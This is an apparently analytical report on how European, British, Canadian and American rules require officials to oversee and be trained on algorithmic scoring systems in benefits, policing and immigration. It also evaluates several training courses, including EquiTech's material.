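Under the deadline for older systems, a public agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design has until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties. Until then, its caseworkers could use the model on thousands of claims with only general literacy measures in place.

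### When the score is the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right covers decisions made by simple formulas as well as by AI. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need such a law to automate these decisions fully. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work against crime.

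In its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the EU Court of Justice limited how far public agencies can rely on the word "solely" by putting an official between the software and the claimant. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it would not disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

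The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also reasoned that treating only the lender's step as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

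This reasoning also applies to public offices. If Haddad's caseworker suspends practically every claim that scores above 70, the agency has in effect made its decision when the software produces the score. It then needs legal authority for an automated decision, and Haddad can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. A training certificate would not change this, because it shows only that the caseworker was able to review the claim.

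A high rate of agreement between officials and an algorithm's score does not by itself show whether the score determines the decision. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. To find out whether the score was decisive, an agency with such a figure would need evidence of how its staff reached their decisions.

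An average agreement rate can also hide how strongly the outcome depends on the score. Suppose the software flags 100 of a caseworker's 1,000 claims. She suspends 97 of the flagged claims and clears three. She also picks out 97 of the 900 unflagged claims for investigation. She has departed from the software in 100 cases, or 10 per cent, and appears fairly independent. But flagged claimants, who are the ones who need the protection of Article 22, still have a 97 per cent chance of losing payments. Agencies should therefore calculate agreement separately for the outputs that hurt people.

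The effect of the output also matters. A flag that only prompts a caseworker to open a file will rarely affect the claimant significantly, but stopping the claimant's rent money will. An agency can reduce both the legal risk and the harm by continuing to pay until someone has examined the evidence.

### Conditions for real influence

The AI Act leaves terms such as "authority" and "support" vague, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not explain what a genuine review involves. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight is more practical, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit their role.

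In the Basque Country, police and later judges received scores for the risk of serious violence between partners, but reportedly they often lacked the training to use them. Some followed the recommendations uncritically. Training could have prevented much of this.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generate debt notices. The EDPS reports that managers set volume targets, which led many employees to process the notices without a proper review. In its account, the staff had the power and understanding to object, but the targets rewarded them for not doing so. The savings target at the Dutch benefits office created a similar conflict.

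The EDPS recommends that training explain how the system works, show cases in which it failed, and include practice in dealing with the most common failures. Reviewers should also learn which error to watch for most closely, which in a fraud office might be the false positive that leaves an honest tenant without money. Where a decision has no objectively correct answer, they need criteria for a good one, particularly for fairness, because an instruction to "be fair" does not specify what a caseworker should compare.

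People become less vigilant when errors are rare, so the paper also suggests measures to use after the course. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could do something similar with closed files. A second official can also check important decisions, ideally without seeing the first official's answer.

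Even a well-trained reviewer cannot correct the faults of every system. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject a system that violates fundamental rights instead of relying on staff to catch its errors, and that they should not make reviewers scapegoats when it fails. The risk of scapegoating grows once the law requires a named, trained overseer. If Haddad loses her home because of a wrongful suspension, the agency can point to the caseworker's training certificate and blame the caseworker for missing the letter. An investigator should then ask how many files the caseworker had to review that day and what would have happened if she had overridden the score.

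## Training duties in Britain, Canada and the United States

British, Canadian and American agencies use much the same kinds of software as their European counterparts, but the EU's AI Act does not set their staff training requirements. Britain has no general AI statute, so its duties come from public law, equality law and data protection law. In Canada's federal government, training requirements depend on a rating of how much harm a system could do. American federal agencies follow a memorandum from the White House budget office.

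### When following a score is unlawful

Suppose Leila Haddad had applied for help with her rent in Britain, under a law that says the agency "may" suspend payments while it investigates. The word "may" gives the agency discretion, which the courts expect it to use in each case. An agency that commits itself in advance to one answer "fetters" its discretion and acts unlawfully.

An agency can still have a policy, even a rigid one, but it breaks the law if it refuses to listen at all to arguments for an exception. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the ministry had listened to the company's case for an exception.

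A cut-off score works like such a policy. The caseworker may start from the agency's usual practice of suspending claims that score above 70. But if she suspends Haddad's money without opening the employer's letter, she has refused to listen. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a short guide for the public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithmic tool probably breaches the rule against fettering. Such reliance may also be improper delegation. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, the minister's own department must exercise it unless legislation allows somebody else to. An official who accepts every score from an outside supplier may in effect have handed the power to the supplier's developers.

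The argument remains uncertain because judges have had little occasion to test it. Zerilli and colleagues looked at six other countries and found none where complaints about procedural fairness under automation bias had become a major concern. Where regulations fix a payment by formula, the official has no discretion to fetter, although a wrong income figure still makes the payment wrong. The delegation argument is also weaker for the benefits department's own software, because since 1998 Parliament has let computers make many social security decisions, provided an officer is responsible for operating them.

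If Haddad won, the court would normally cancel the suspension and tell the agency to decide again. The agency could then read the letter and lawfully reach the same result. To win, she would need evidence of how the caseworker had decided, and a file note containing only "score 78" would help her greatly. The caseworker's training certificate would do little to help the agency's defence, especially as Zerilli and colleagues report that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training.

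The guide recommends barring staff from interfering with software's output where the software performs much better than people at part of a task. That is sensible for adding up income, but if staff were deciding whether to suspend someone's rent money, it would fetter their discretion, which the guide's legal argument warns against. An agency that followed this advice would first have to separate the calculation from the decision, and train staff to know which one they were doing.

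### The equality duty and the Bridges judgment

The rule against fettering discretion concerns individual cases, while the most important British rule on the treatment of groups is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. It requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Equality and Human Rights Commission advises that the duty covers AI that authorities buy as well as AI they build. Its guide is for people who train staff as well as those who choose the systems.

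The leading judgment on how the duty applies to algorithms is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales gave in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near police cameras in Cardiff. South Wales Police were using software that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software found a likely match, it alerted an operator, and police approached the person only if the operator and an officer on the street both thought the match was right.

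The court found the police's use of the system unlawful on several grounds, including breach of the equality duty. The police had breached that duty because they never tried to find out, themselves or through an independent expert, whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose the software's training data. The judges thought this understandable, but it did not excuse the police, because an authority cannot pass its equality duty to a supplier.

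The police argued that human review protected the public. The court held that this review did not satisfy the duty, because the duty concerns the process an authority follows when it adopts and uses a system. Checking each match later therefore does not replace investigating the software. The court's second reason was that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces, as criminal courts have long recognised.

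Figures in the case show another reason why reviewers could not have done the job. Over about a year the system produced 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The false alerts made up 124 of the 188 for men (66 per cent) and 84 of the 102 for women (82 per cent). This difference suggests bias against women but does not prove it, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. If 40,000 of each had done so, the system would have wrongly flagged 3.1 men and 2.1 women per thousand, a higher rate for men. With 40,000 men and 10,000 women, the rate for women would have been 8.4 per thousand. The software deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, which protected their privacy but also removed the figures needed to test for discrimination.

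An operator could therefore reject every false match and never learn whether the system picked out one group more often. The lesson of *Bridges* is mainly for people who commission systems, who need to know which tests to demand and what to do if a supplier refuses. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at stricter match settings, but more false alerts for Black people at looser ones. Operators need to learn about this effect of the setting if they or their managers can change it.

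### What the Information Commissioner wants staff to learn

British data protection guidance contains the fullest list of what to teach the officials themselves. The ICO's *Task 5* covers decisions that are not fully automated, and states that staff must have learned to use the software's results responsibly and fairly if they are to be "meaningfully involved".

The ICO's list starts with how machine learning works. Staff should understand that results are based on probability and know how to read signs of uncertainty such as error bars. They should also learn the system's strengths and limits, and that different measures of its performance can conflict. The ICO also tells trainers not to describe AI in human terms. A caseworker who hears that the software "suspects" Haddad may well assume it has considered her explanation.

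The next part of the list covers how to use an output in a single case. Haddad's caseworker should know which data raised the score, decide which matter here, and combine them with what she knows about Haddad. She would learn that the March income discrepancy contributed to the score of 78, see that the employer's letter accounts for it, and give the score little weight. This requires information that many agencies do not provide. Ama Boateng's reviewer at the Dutch benefits office could not have done it, because his screen did not show why the model had selected her.

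The ICO gives over-trust and distrust equal attention. It warns that some staff comply because disagreeing could get them into trouble, while others rely too much on common sense and experience. It recommends teaching typical misjudgements to counter over-trust, such as assuming that any cluster in the data must mean something. It also recommends demonstrating useful patterns that people would have missed, to counter distrust. This is more balanced than the EU's AI Act, which mentions only automation bias.

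The ICO also wants strong accountability so that staff act on good reasons, although it identifies fear of accountability as a cause of over-compliance. Holding officials to account for their reasons whether they accept or reject an output would probably resolve this tension. If managers ask questions only after an override, accountability will push staff towards agreement, as it did in Polish job centres.

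The list contains little on discrimination. It mentions "discriminatory harm" as one danger of over-reliance and warns staff against ignoring social patterns outside the statistics, but it does not include protected characteristics, indirect discrimination or proxies as training topics. A caseworker who had learned everything on the list could still see nothing wrong with closing the claims of deaf people who miss a telephone check. The list also does not include any test of what staff have learned.

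### "Meaningful human involvement" after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on automated decisions, and the ICO confirms that all its data protection provisions are now in force. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal matters such as someone's finances or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

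Fraud scoring is a form of profiling, so the more Haddad's suspension depends on her score of 78, the harder it is for the agency to say that the caseworker was meaningfully involved. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance adds criteria for reviewers, such as authority to change the outcome.

The Act also made full automation easier. The previous law allowed significant automated decisions only in a few situations, but the Act generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An agency whose reviewers approve everything can therefore lawfully either train and equip them properly or stop presenting its decisions as reviewed and offer the safeguards instead. The second option may sometimes be more honest, but a tenant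 who has to ask for human intervention after losing her rent money is worse off than one whose caseworker read the letter first.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government sets out training duties in far more detail. The Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, binds most federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

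Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The following table gives the requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Likely effects | Training | Human involvement | Approval |
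|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Documentation on design and functions | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | Documentation and completed courses | Set points for intervention; a person takes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, permanent | Documentation, recurring courses and a means to verify completion | As at level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

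The directive's stated purpose is for employees to be able to "review, explain and oversee" a system. At level II, a department can meet the training duty with documentation, in effect a manual. Manuals are useful, but few people learn how to question a score from them.

Level I requires no training, even for systems that affect people's money. One employment insurance system predicts which claims a recalculation would not change, so that officers can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system show level I, with no peer review, notice to claimants or analysis of effects on different groups. If the prediction is wrong, a claimant may miss money she was owed. Officers recalculate when a claimant asks about a file, but that mostly helps people who suspect a mistake.

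The requirements therefore depend on the score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page explains that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level. However, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points in the questionnaire's mitigation section has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent, which can change the level. A system with a raw score of 55 per cent would drop to about 47 per cent, moving from level III to level II. A human would no longer have to make the final decision, and the system's officers would no longer have to complete a course.

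### One visa system through the levels

Nasreen Akhtar, an invented applicant, lives in Dhaka and wants to visit her daughter in Toronto. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses statistical models to sort visitor visa applications like hers. It began in 2018 with applications from China and India. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for its minister, the department added a third model for all other countries in January 2022.

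The models sort applications by complexity. If Akhtar's is routine, the system automatically approves her eligibility, which covers matters such as whether she can pay for the trip and is likely to go home. An officer then checks that she isn't inadmissible for another reason, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. If her application is not routine, an officer also assesses her eligibility. The system cannot refuse her or recommend refusal.

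IRCC's assessment put the system at level II. At level I, Akhtar's officer would not have been entitled even to documentation. At level III, he would have had to complete a course, and the head of the department would have had to approve the system. At level IV, he would have had to repeat the course periodically, with someone checking that he did, and the system would have needed approval from ministers. His part in the decision would have been the same at every level, because IRCC already leaves the final decision to officers. For this system, the rating mainly determines how much officers learn about it and how senior the person who approves it must be.

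Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official assessment behind the level II rating with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessment described the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One applicant, a pregnant woman due in November, wanted her parents with her. IRCC had already refused them once that year, and she feared that another refusal would harm their future chances. The department can call a refusal reversible because visitors can apply again, but a later approval might come after the birth. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and software did not refuse the woman's parents. Still, her case suggests that a questionnaire may underestimate the harm caused by a delay or refusal.

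The officers' training is unusual in that, according to IRCC's assessment, they do not know the rules the system uses and receive no information about its analysis. This is a sensible way to prevent automation bias, since an officer cannot defer to a score he never sees. But he also cannot explain the sorting to Akhtar or notice a fault in it, and he may even draw his own conclusions when the system leaves her eligibility for him to decide.

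Discrimination can occur even when a system automates only approvals. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries. The system approves the eligibility of 600 from the first and 200 from the second, and officers refuse a fifth of the applications they assess themselves. They refuse 80 people from the first country and 160 from the second, although the software has refused nobody and the officers have applied the same standard to every file. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the second country's extra 400 files needed closer examination, which no officer could tell from their own caseload. IRCC says that it reviews the system for potential discriminatory effects, and that review matters far more here than officer training.

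### The 2025 amendment and the evidence of compliance

In November 2024 the Government of Canada circulated *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that would have required training for every employee who develops, uses or manages a system or makes decisions relating to it, at all four levels. The training would have fitted each person's role and, at levels III and IV, would also have covered technical aspects and recurred. Departments would have had to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. But the draft dropped the only check in the existing text, the level IV requirement to verify that staff had completed their courses.

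The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, more testing and monitoring, and consistency with other policies. The summary does not mention training, so the draft is better evidence of what officials wanted than of what departments must now do. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk under Canadian rules.

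There is little evidence that departments follow the training rules. The 2024 draft would have required a senior official to approve a summary of how each system met the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system was used. This would have created a record and identified the official responsible, though departments have a clear incentive to judge their own compliance favourably. In June 2026, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) still stressed compliance with the directive but gave no figures for it.

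Canada's public register of government AI, which appeared in November 2025, contains little information about training. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that they rarely specified how staff learned to interpret outputs or recognise failures. This does not show that staff lack training, because the register has no field for it and the government compiled the first version from existing documents. Many of the systems are also internal tools, such as chatbots for finding documents, that make no decisions about the public. But a Canadian cannot find out from the register whether the officer in her case took a course, which could be fixed by adding a line about training to each entry.

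### The American memoranda

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 to replace the Biden administration's M-24-10 of March 2024. Both set minimum practices for AI that could seriously affect people. The 2025 memorandum merged the earlier categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect. Certain uses are presumed to qualify, including some in benefits, hiring and law enforcement.

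An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. Its operators must have enough training and assessment to interpret its output, act on it properly and manage the risks. The training should recur at intervals the agency chooses and cover the particular product and use, so a general course on AI would not be enough. This focus on the specific product and use is a strength of the American approach. The memorandum also requires suitable human oversight and accountability, a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for people to seek human review of decisions that harm them.

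The weak point in the American rule is the phrase "principal basis". Suppose an agency tells the budget office that its caseworkers weigh each fraud score against all the other evidence, so the score is only a minor factor. If that is true, the system may not count as high-impact, in which case the rule would not require the agency to train the caseworkers. But the claim is true only if the caseworkers already know how to weigh a score. Canada avoids this problem by covering any system that assists a decision.

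The two memoranda differ most on discrimination. Under the 2024 text, agencies had to assess whether AI that affects rights produced significant disparities between demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They also had to monitor for discrimination once the system was in use and consult affected communities. The 2025 text has no separate practice for discrimination. Agencies must still consider civil rights in their impact assessments, and anti-discrimination law still binds them. But a federal benefits agency could now meet the minimum practices without comparing its false positives for Black and white claimants, or for people with and without disabilities.

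In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. That December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include many state and local agencies. In the same month the budget office issued M-26-04, on "unbiased" AI. It covers the factual accuracy and ideological neutrality of large language models that agencies buy, not whether a score treats claimants equally. American trainers who offer courses on AI bias therefore now have to specify which kind of bias they mean.

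Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. By late 2026, an agency should have stopped using any high-impact system that lacked them, unless its chief AI officer had granted a waiver or the system was part of a limited pilot. This supervision is internal, because the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to Allegheny County's call screeners or to most of the people who run American welfare programmes, who work for states or counties.

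### Who must learn what, and who checks

Of the training provisions compared in the table, only the Canadian and American ones are binding instructions to government bodies. The ICO's list is guidance on how to meet the law.

| Source | Who should learn | What | When | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: ICO guidance | Staff who use AI results in decisions that are not fully automated | Basics of machine learning, limits, over-trust, distrust, applying results to individuals | Before use, with continuing education | None specified |
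| Canada: 2023 directive | Employees who review, explain or oversee a system, from level II | Its design, function and implementation | Courses from level III, recurring at level IV | Proof of completion, level IV only |
| Canada: 2024 draft | Everyone who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions with a system | Use and explanation, with technical aspects from level III | Recurring from level III | None specified |
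| United States: M-25-21 | People who operate high-impact AI | Interpreting and acting on outputs, managing risks | At intervals the agency chooses | "Assessment", with no common standard |

The American memorandum comes closest to requiring evidence that training works, because it requires assessment as well as courses. But each agency can choose its own assessment, and a multiple-choice quiz would presumably be enough. None of these provisions requires an agency to test officials on realistic files that include some wrong outputs and count how many they catch. The EU's requirement of actual competence, due in December 2027, does not prescribe a test either.

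None of the three countries clearly requires front-line officials to learn to recognise discrimination. Britain's equality duty and Canada's analysis of effects on different groups give that work to the authority or the project team. This is reasonable for bias inside the software, as *Bridges* shows, because officials do not see the figures. But it does not address bias that officials add themselves. Even perfect testing of the model would not prevent a caseworker from telephoning Berg about his score of 78 but suspending Haddad because of hers. Canada's 2024 draft would at least have made such a pattern easier to find, since a department that records every override can check whose cases its officials reconsider.

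## Two kinds of course: EquiTech on discrimination and general AI training

Some organisations teach officials to recognise discrimination even where no rule clearly requires such training. EquiTech, an EU-funded project in Estonia and Lithuania, produced teaching material for public servants on discriminatory algorithms. Courses in generative AI tools such as ChatGPT reach far more officials. The American non-profit InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 public employees. A 20-hour course in Brazil's Federal District has before-and-after figures from two government offices.

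### Four levels of evidence

An organisation can judge a course by four levels of evidence, much like those the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in the 1950s. The lowest is satisfaction or confidence. Leila Haddad's caseworker might tick a box to say she now feels able to question a fraud score. The second is knowledge, which she shows if she answers in a test that a score of 78 does not mean a 78 per cent chance of fraud.

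The third level is behaviour on real files. Back at work, the caseworker opens the employer's letter before suspending any money, and she phones Haddad as readily as she phones Berg. The highest level is outcomes for the people affected. Fewer honest tenants lose their rent money, and no ethnic group loses it more often than others in similar circumstances.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the software were no more likely to follow its advice. A caseworker may also know exactly what a score means but have only ninety seconds to review the file. Outcomes can improve without training, for instance because the agency raises its cut-off from 70 to 80. Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of a course from such changes, and some have used one in controlled trials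 on over-reliance and biased treatment.

### The EquiTech material for public servants

Lips and Joamets (2025) wrote *Educational Material for Public Servants* at Tallinn University of Technology to help officials understand bias and discrimination in AI systems. Of its 27 pages of text, eleven are about what AI is and how it works, eight about bias and discrimination, and five about responsibility and prevention. The other three contain an introduction and a description of a government chatbot.

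The chapters on AI define terms such as machine learning and neural networks, then follow a model through eight steps from collecting data to retraining. Lips and Joamets suggest using roughly 70 per cent of the data to train a model, 15 per cent to adjust it and 15 per cent to test it, but caseworkers do not make this choice. More usefully, they count a decision as algorithmic even if the algorithm that influenced it was a fixed set of rules, so their readers would not overlook a system like the simple risk profile that the Dutch student-finance agency used for home visits.

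The closest thing to an exercise is in the chapter on AI in daily life, where readers guess which of two faces is a real photograph. This shows them how convincing fake images have become but does not prepare them to interpret a risk score.

In the legal part, Lips and Joamets define direct and indirect discrimination under Estonian law and explain when an authority can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a group. Their examples of proxies are well chosen because officials see them in ordinary files. A first name can indicate a person's age, and gaps in an employment history often indicate a woman who took parental leave. They also explain that a complaint may belong with the equality commissioner, the Chancellor of Justice, a court or a labour dispute committee, but admit that nobody has settled how these bodies should handle discrimination by AI.

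The teaching material leaves out a limit of Estonian law that matters in a benefits office. According to the project's own audit, *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia, 2024), the Equal Treatment Act did not protect people from age or disability discrimination in services, including public services. A deaf claimant who lost money over a missed telephone check would have had to rely on the constitution, which the auditors thought was of little practical use without a more specific law. An official who had read only the material's list of protected characteristics would assume that the Act covered the claimant.

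Most of the examples come from private companies. A German woman in her forties could not get a loan because the lender's software treated her as likely to divorce. Facebook showed a lorry driver's job advertisement almost entirely to men, although the advertiser had not asked it to. Amazon gave up a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring to reject women. A trainer could use these vivid cases to ask learners whether each one is direct or indirect discrimination and what evidence they would need to decide, though Lips and Joamets don't include these questions.

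The only benefits case is the Dutch childcare scandal, which Lips and Joamets cover in one paragraph based on Wikipedia. They date the system to 2020, years after its introduction, and attribute the harm to errors and assumptions in the data. They do not mention nationality, the factor that made this a case of discrimination.

Another example in the teaching material contains a mistake that training should teach officials to avoid. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare members of Congress with police photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Lips and Joamets give an error rate above 40 per cent for some minority members. They appear to have misread a different figure, since the organisation had reported that nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. That is about 11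 false matches among 107 people, so the error rate was roughly 10 per cent for people of colour, compared with about 4 per cent for white members.

The chapter on responsibility covers officials who make decisions with AI in one sentence, which describes their duty as "interpreting and implementing AI decisions in as objective manner as possible". This is poor advice because it treats the AI's output as the decision and the official as the person who carries it out.

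The chapter on prevention lists four measures that developers and managers would carry out, such as balancing the training data and testing systems for bias. Lips and Joamets then summarise human oversight under the AI Act in three points. Overseers must understand the system well enough to react to problems, know about automation bias, and be ready to stop using the system if in doubt. Haddad's caseworker cannot switch off a fraud model when one score looks wrong, but she needs to know that she may disregard that score. The Act also provides for this, though the summary omits it.

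Lips and Joamets also state that people who make decisions with AI trust it too much and rarely question it. The Dutch civil servants who mostly ignored an algorithm's score and the Pennsylvania call screeners who overrode one are counterexamples. An official who believed this claim would watch for over-reliance in herself and miss the opposite error of relying on AI too little.

By the end, a careful reader should be able to define the two forms of discrimination, recognise some common proxies and say where someone might file a complaint, but will not have practised any of this on a case. Lips and Joamets set no test. They describe their aim as understanding and do not list anything learners should be able to do.

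EquiTech also offers an online course on preventing algorithmic bias in the public sector. The *EquiTech Project* page from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office describes the course as taking about an hour and ending with a certificate, but reports no results for learners. The project also planned practical training sessions, but these were for software developers.

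### The version for developers

EquiTech's second text, *Educational Material for Data Scientists, Data Protection Specialists, and Developers* (Lips and Joamets, 2025), replaces the chapters on daily life and on how AI works with eight pages on European law. Most of the rest is the same, including the examples and the single sentence about officials.

The idea was apparently to teach each group what it lacked, technology for officials and law for developers. That is reasonable, but some of the law officials most need is now only in the developers' version. One example is the EU directive that prohibits discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in social benefits, which would apply directly if Haddad's caseworker treated her worse because of her surname. The developers' version also explains that another directive covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation only at work.

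Developers read how the GDPR limits fully automated decisions, and how the AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data to detect bias. Officials read only that the GDPR refers to "human intervention". A page on these rules would be more useful to a benefits caseworker than the proportions she is given for splitting a dataset.

### What the audit found

In November 2024, before Lips and Joamets published their material, the project's partners audited three systems chosen from more than 140 uses of AI in the Estonian public sector. The three were Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on government websites; OTT, which helps counsellors at the Unemployment Insurance Fund; and ABC Gates, which compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs at the border.

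The auditors read documents, spoke to three experts and sent questions to the responsible institutions. They did not test any outputs, so they could not establish whether a system discriminated, only whether the institution checked for discrimination. They found no equality impact assessments and no tools for detecting bias for any of the three systems. For the border gates, this finding was partly an assumption, because the interior ministry was still mapping its AI systems and could not answer the questions.

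OTT is the most relevant of the three to officials who make decisions about people. Its model was trained on five years of data about unemployed people, including their sex, education, work history and health restrictions. It estimates a client's chance of finding a job within a year and of becoming unemployed again, and it shows the counsellor which factors affected the estimate.

Suppose OTT estimates that a woman with a health restriction has a low chance of finding work. The estimate may be accurate partly because employers discriminate against people like her. Her counsellor could offer more help or decide that help would be wasted. To see which happens more often, the Fund would have to compare the help counsellors offer to clients who have similar needs, with and without health restrictions.

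The Fund had found no case of discrimination and attributed this to the fact that a person makes the final decision. The Court of Appeal had rejected a similar argument in *Bridges*. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that there was no discrimination. Clients do not see their estimates, and the Fund had no procedure for telling them that AI had supported a decision, so they could hardly complain about its use.

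The experts had never considered bias and discrimination, and said neither could occur in their systems. They counted only final decisions as automated, so they overlooked earlier steps where an algorithm could have influenced the result. The Commissioner's Office and its partners concluded that officials and developers needed to learn about discrimination, and that institutions needed guidelines and an assessment checklist. Three experts are a very small sample, but they worked closely with these systems, and if they had not thought about discrimination, ordinary users probably hadn't either.

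So it is odd that the teaching material uses Bürokratt as its case study and leaves out OTT. At the time of the audit, Bürokratt mostly gave prepared answers to general questions and made no decisions about anyone. Lips and Joamets also write that Bürokratt uses various methods to identify signs of bias, but the auditors had found none a few months earlier. Practice may have changed after the audit, or the material may describe a plan as if it were already in place. Officials learning to question assurances about software should at least hear what the auditors found.

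### A Council of Europe module for cities

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has an online module on how local authorities can keep automated decisions from discriminating. Learners read part of a policy brief, think about four sets of questions and take a short knowledge test.

The first question is whether the learner's city carries out risk assessments. The second is whether one part of the organisation developed the system and another uses it, and whether everyone relevant took part in the development. The learner then considers whether a decision's effect is reversible and how long it will last, and finally whether the system uses personal information, who controls it and who collected the training data.

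These are good questions for a manager. If Haddad's agency suspended her money for six weeks and then repaid it, an official might call the decision reversible, but by then her landlord might have evicted her. Asking who developed the system could reveal that the caseworkers first saw it when it appeared on their screens. But none of the questions covers which groups the system selects more often, or whether a caseworker can disagree with it.

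Both test questions for this module concern procurement. The first is which practical aspects of a purchase help prevent discrimination. The correct answers are to describe problems rather than prescribe a solution, highlight limitations and transparency, and work with a diverse team from several disciplines. The second is which tools a city can require, and the correct answers are risk assessment, continuing cooperation with contractors, transparency requirements, and auditing and evaluation.

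The emphasis on procurement is sensible, because the people who buy a system can demand figures that caseworkers never see. But some of the wrong answers are too obvious. Few learners would choose to assess only the financial side of a system or to send information only to the IT department, and anyone who picked the most responsible-sounding options would do well without learning much. "Respecting trade secrets" is a more interesting wrong answer. As *Bridges* showed, a supplier's secrecy does not excuse an authority from checking for bias. But authorities often have to respect trade secrets, so a better question would be how they could get evidence of bias without the secret data, for example by commissioning an independent test.

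The module reaches the second level of evidence because it checks knowledge and shows learners their results. A harder test would show whether learners could apply that knowledge to a contract.

### What InnovateUS learned from 250,000 public employees

InnovateUS's main AI course for individual officials is free and self-paced. Its two parts, listed on the *At-your-own pace online courses* page, are "Using GenAI in Government" and "Understanding Risks and Building Resilience". The series focuses on practical uses at work, according to InnovateUS's *District of Columbia AI Learning Hub*. The part on risks may well cover bias, but the course is mainly for officials who choose to use a chatbot, rather than those who are given a score about a claimant without asking for it.

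The organisation published its first report on its learners in October 2026. *From Curiosity to Capability*, Reboot Democracy's article about the report, says that the total of 250,000 includes courses and workshops on data analysis and human-centred design as well as AI. InnovateUS trained about 33,000 people in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio.

The report draws on 106,300 pre-course and 67,002 post-course surveys that learners completed between June 2024 and May 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* that 51 per cent of learners had never used generative AI, and another 14 per cent had tried it privately but not at work. Among non-users, 28 per cent thought it did not apply to their job, 23 per cent did not know how to use it, and 19 per cent did not know whether they were allowed to.

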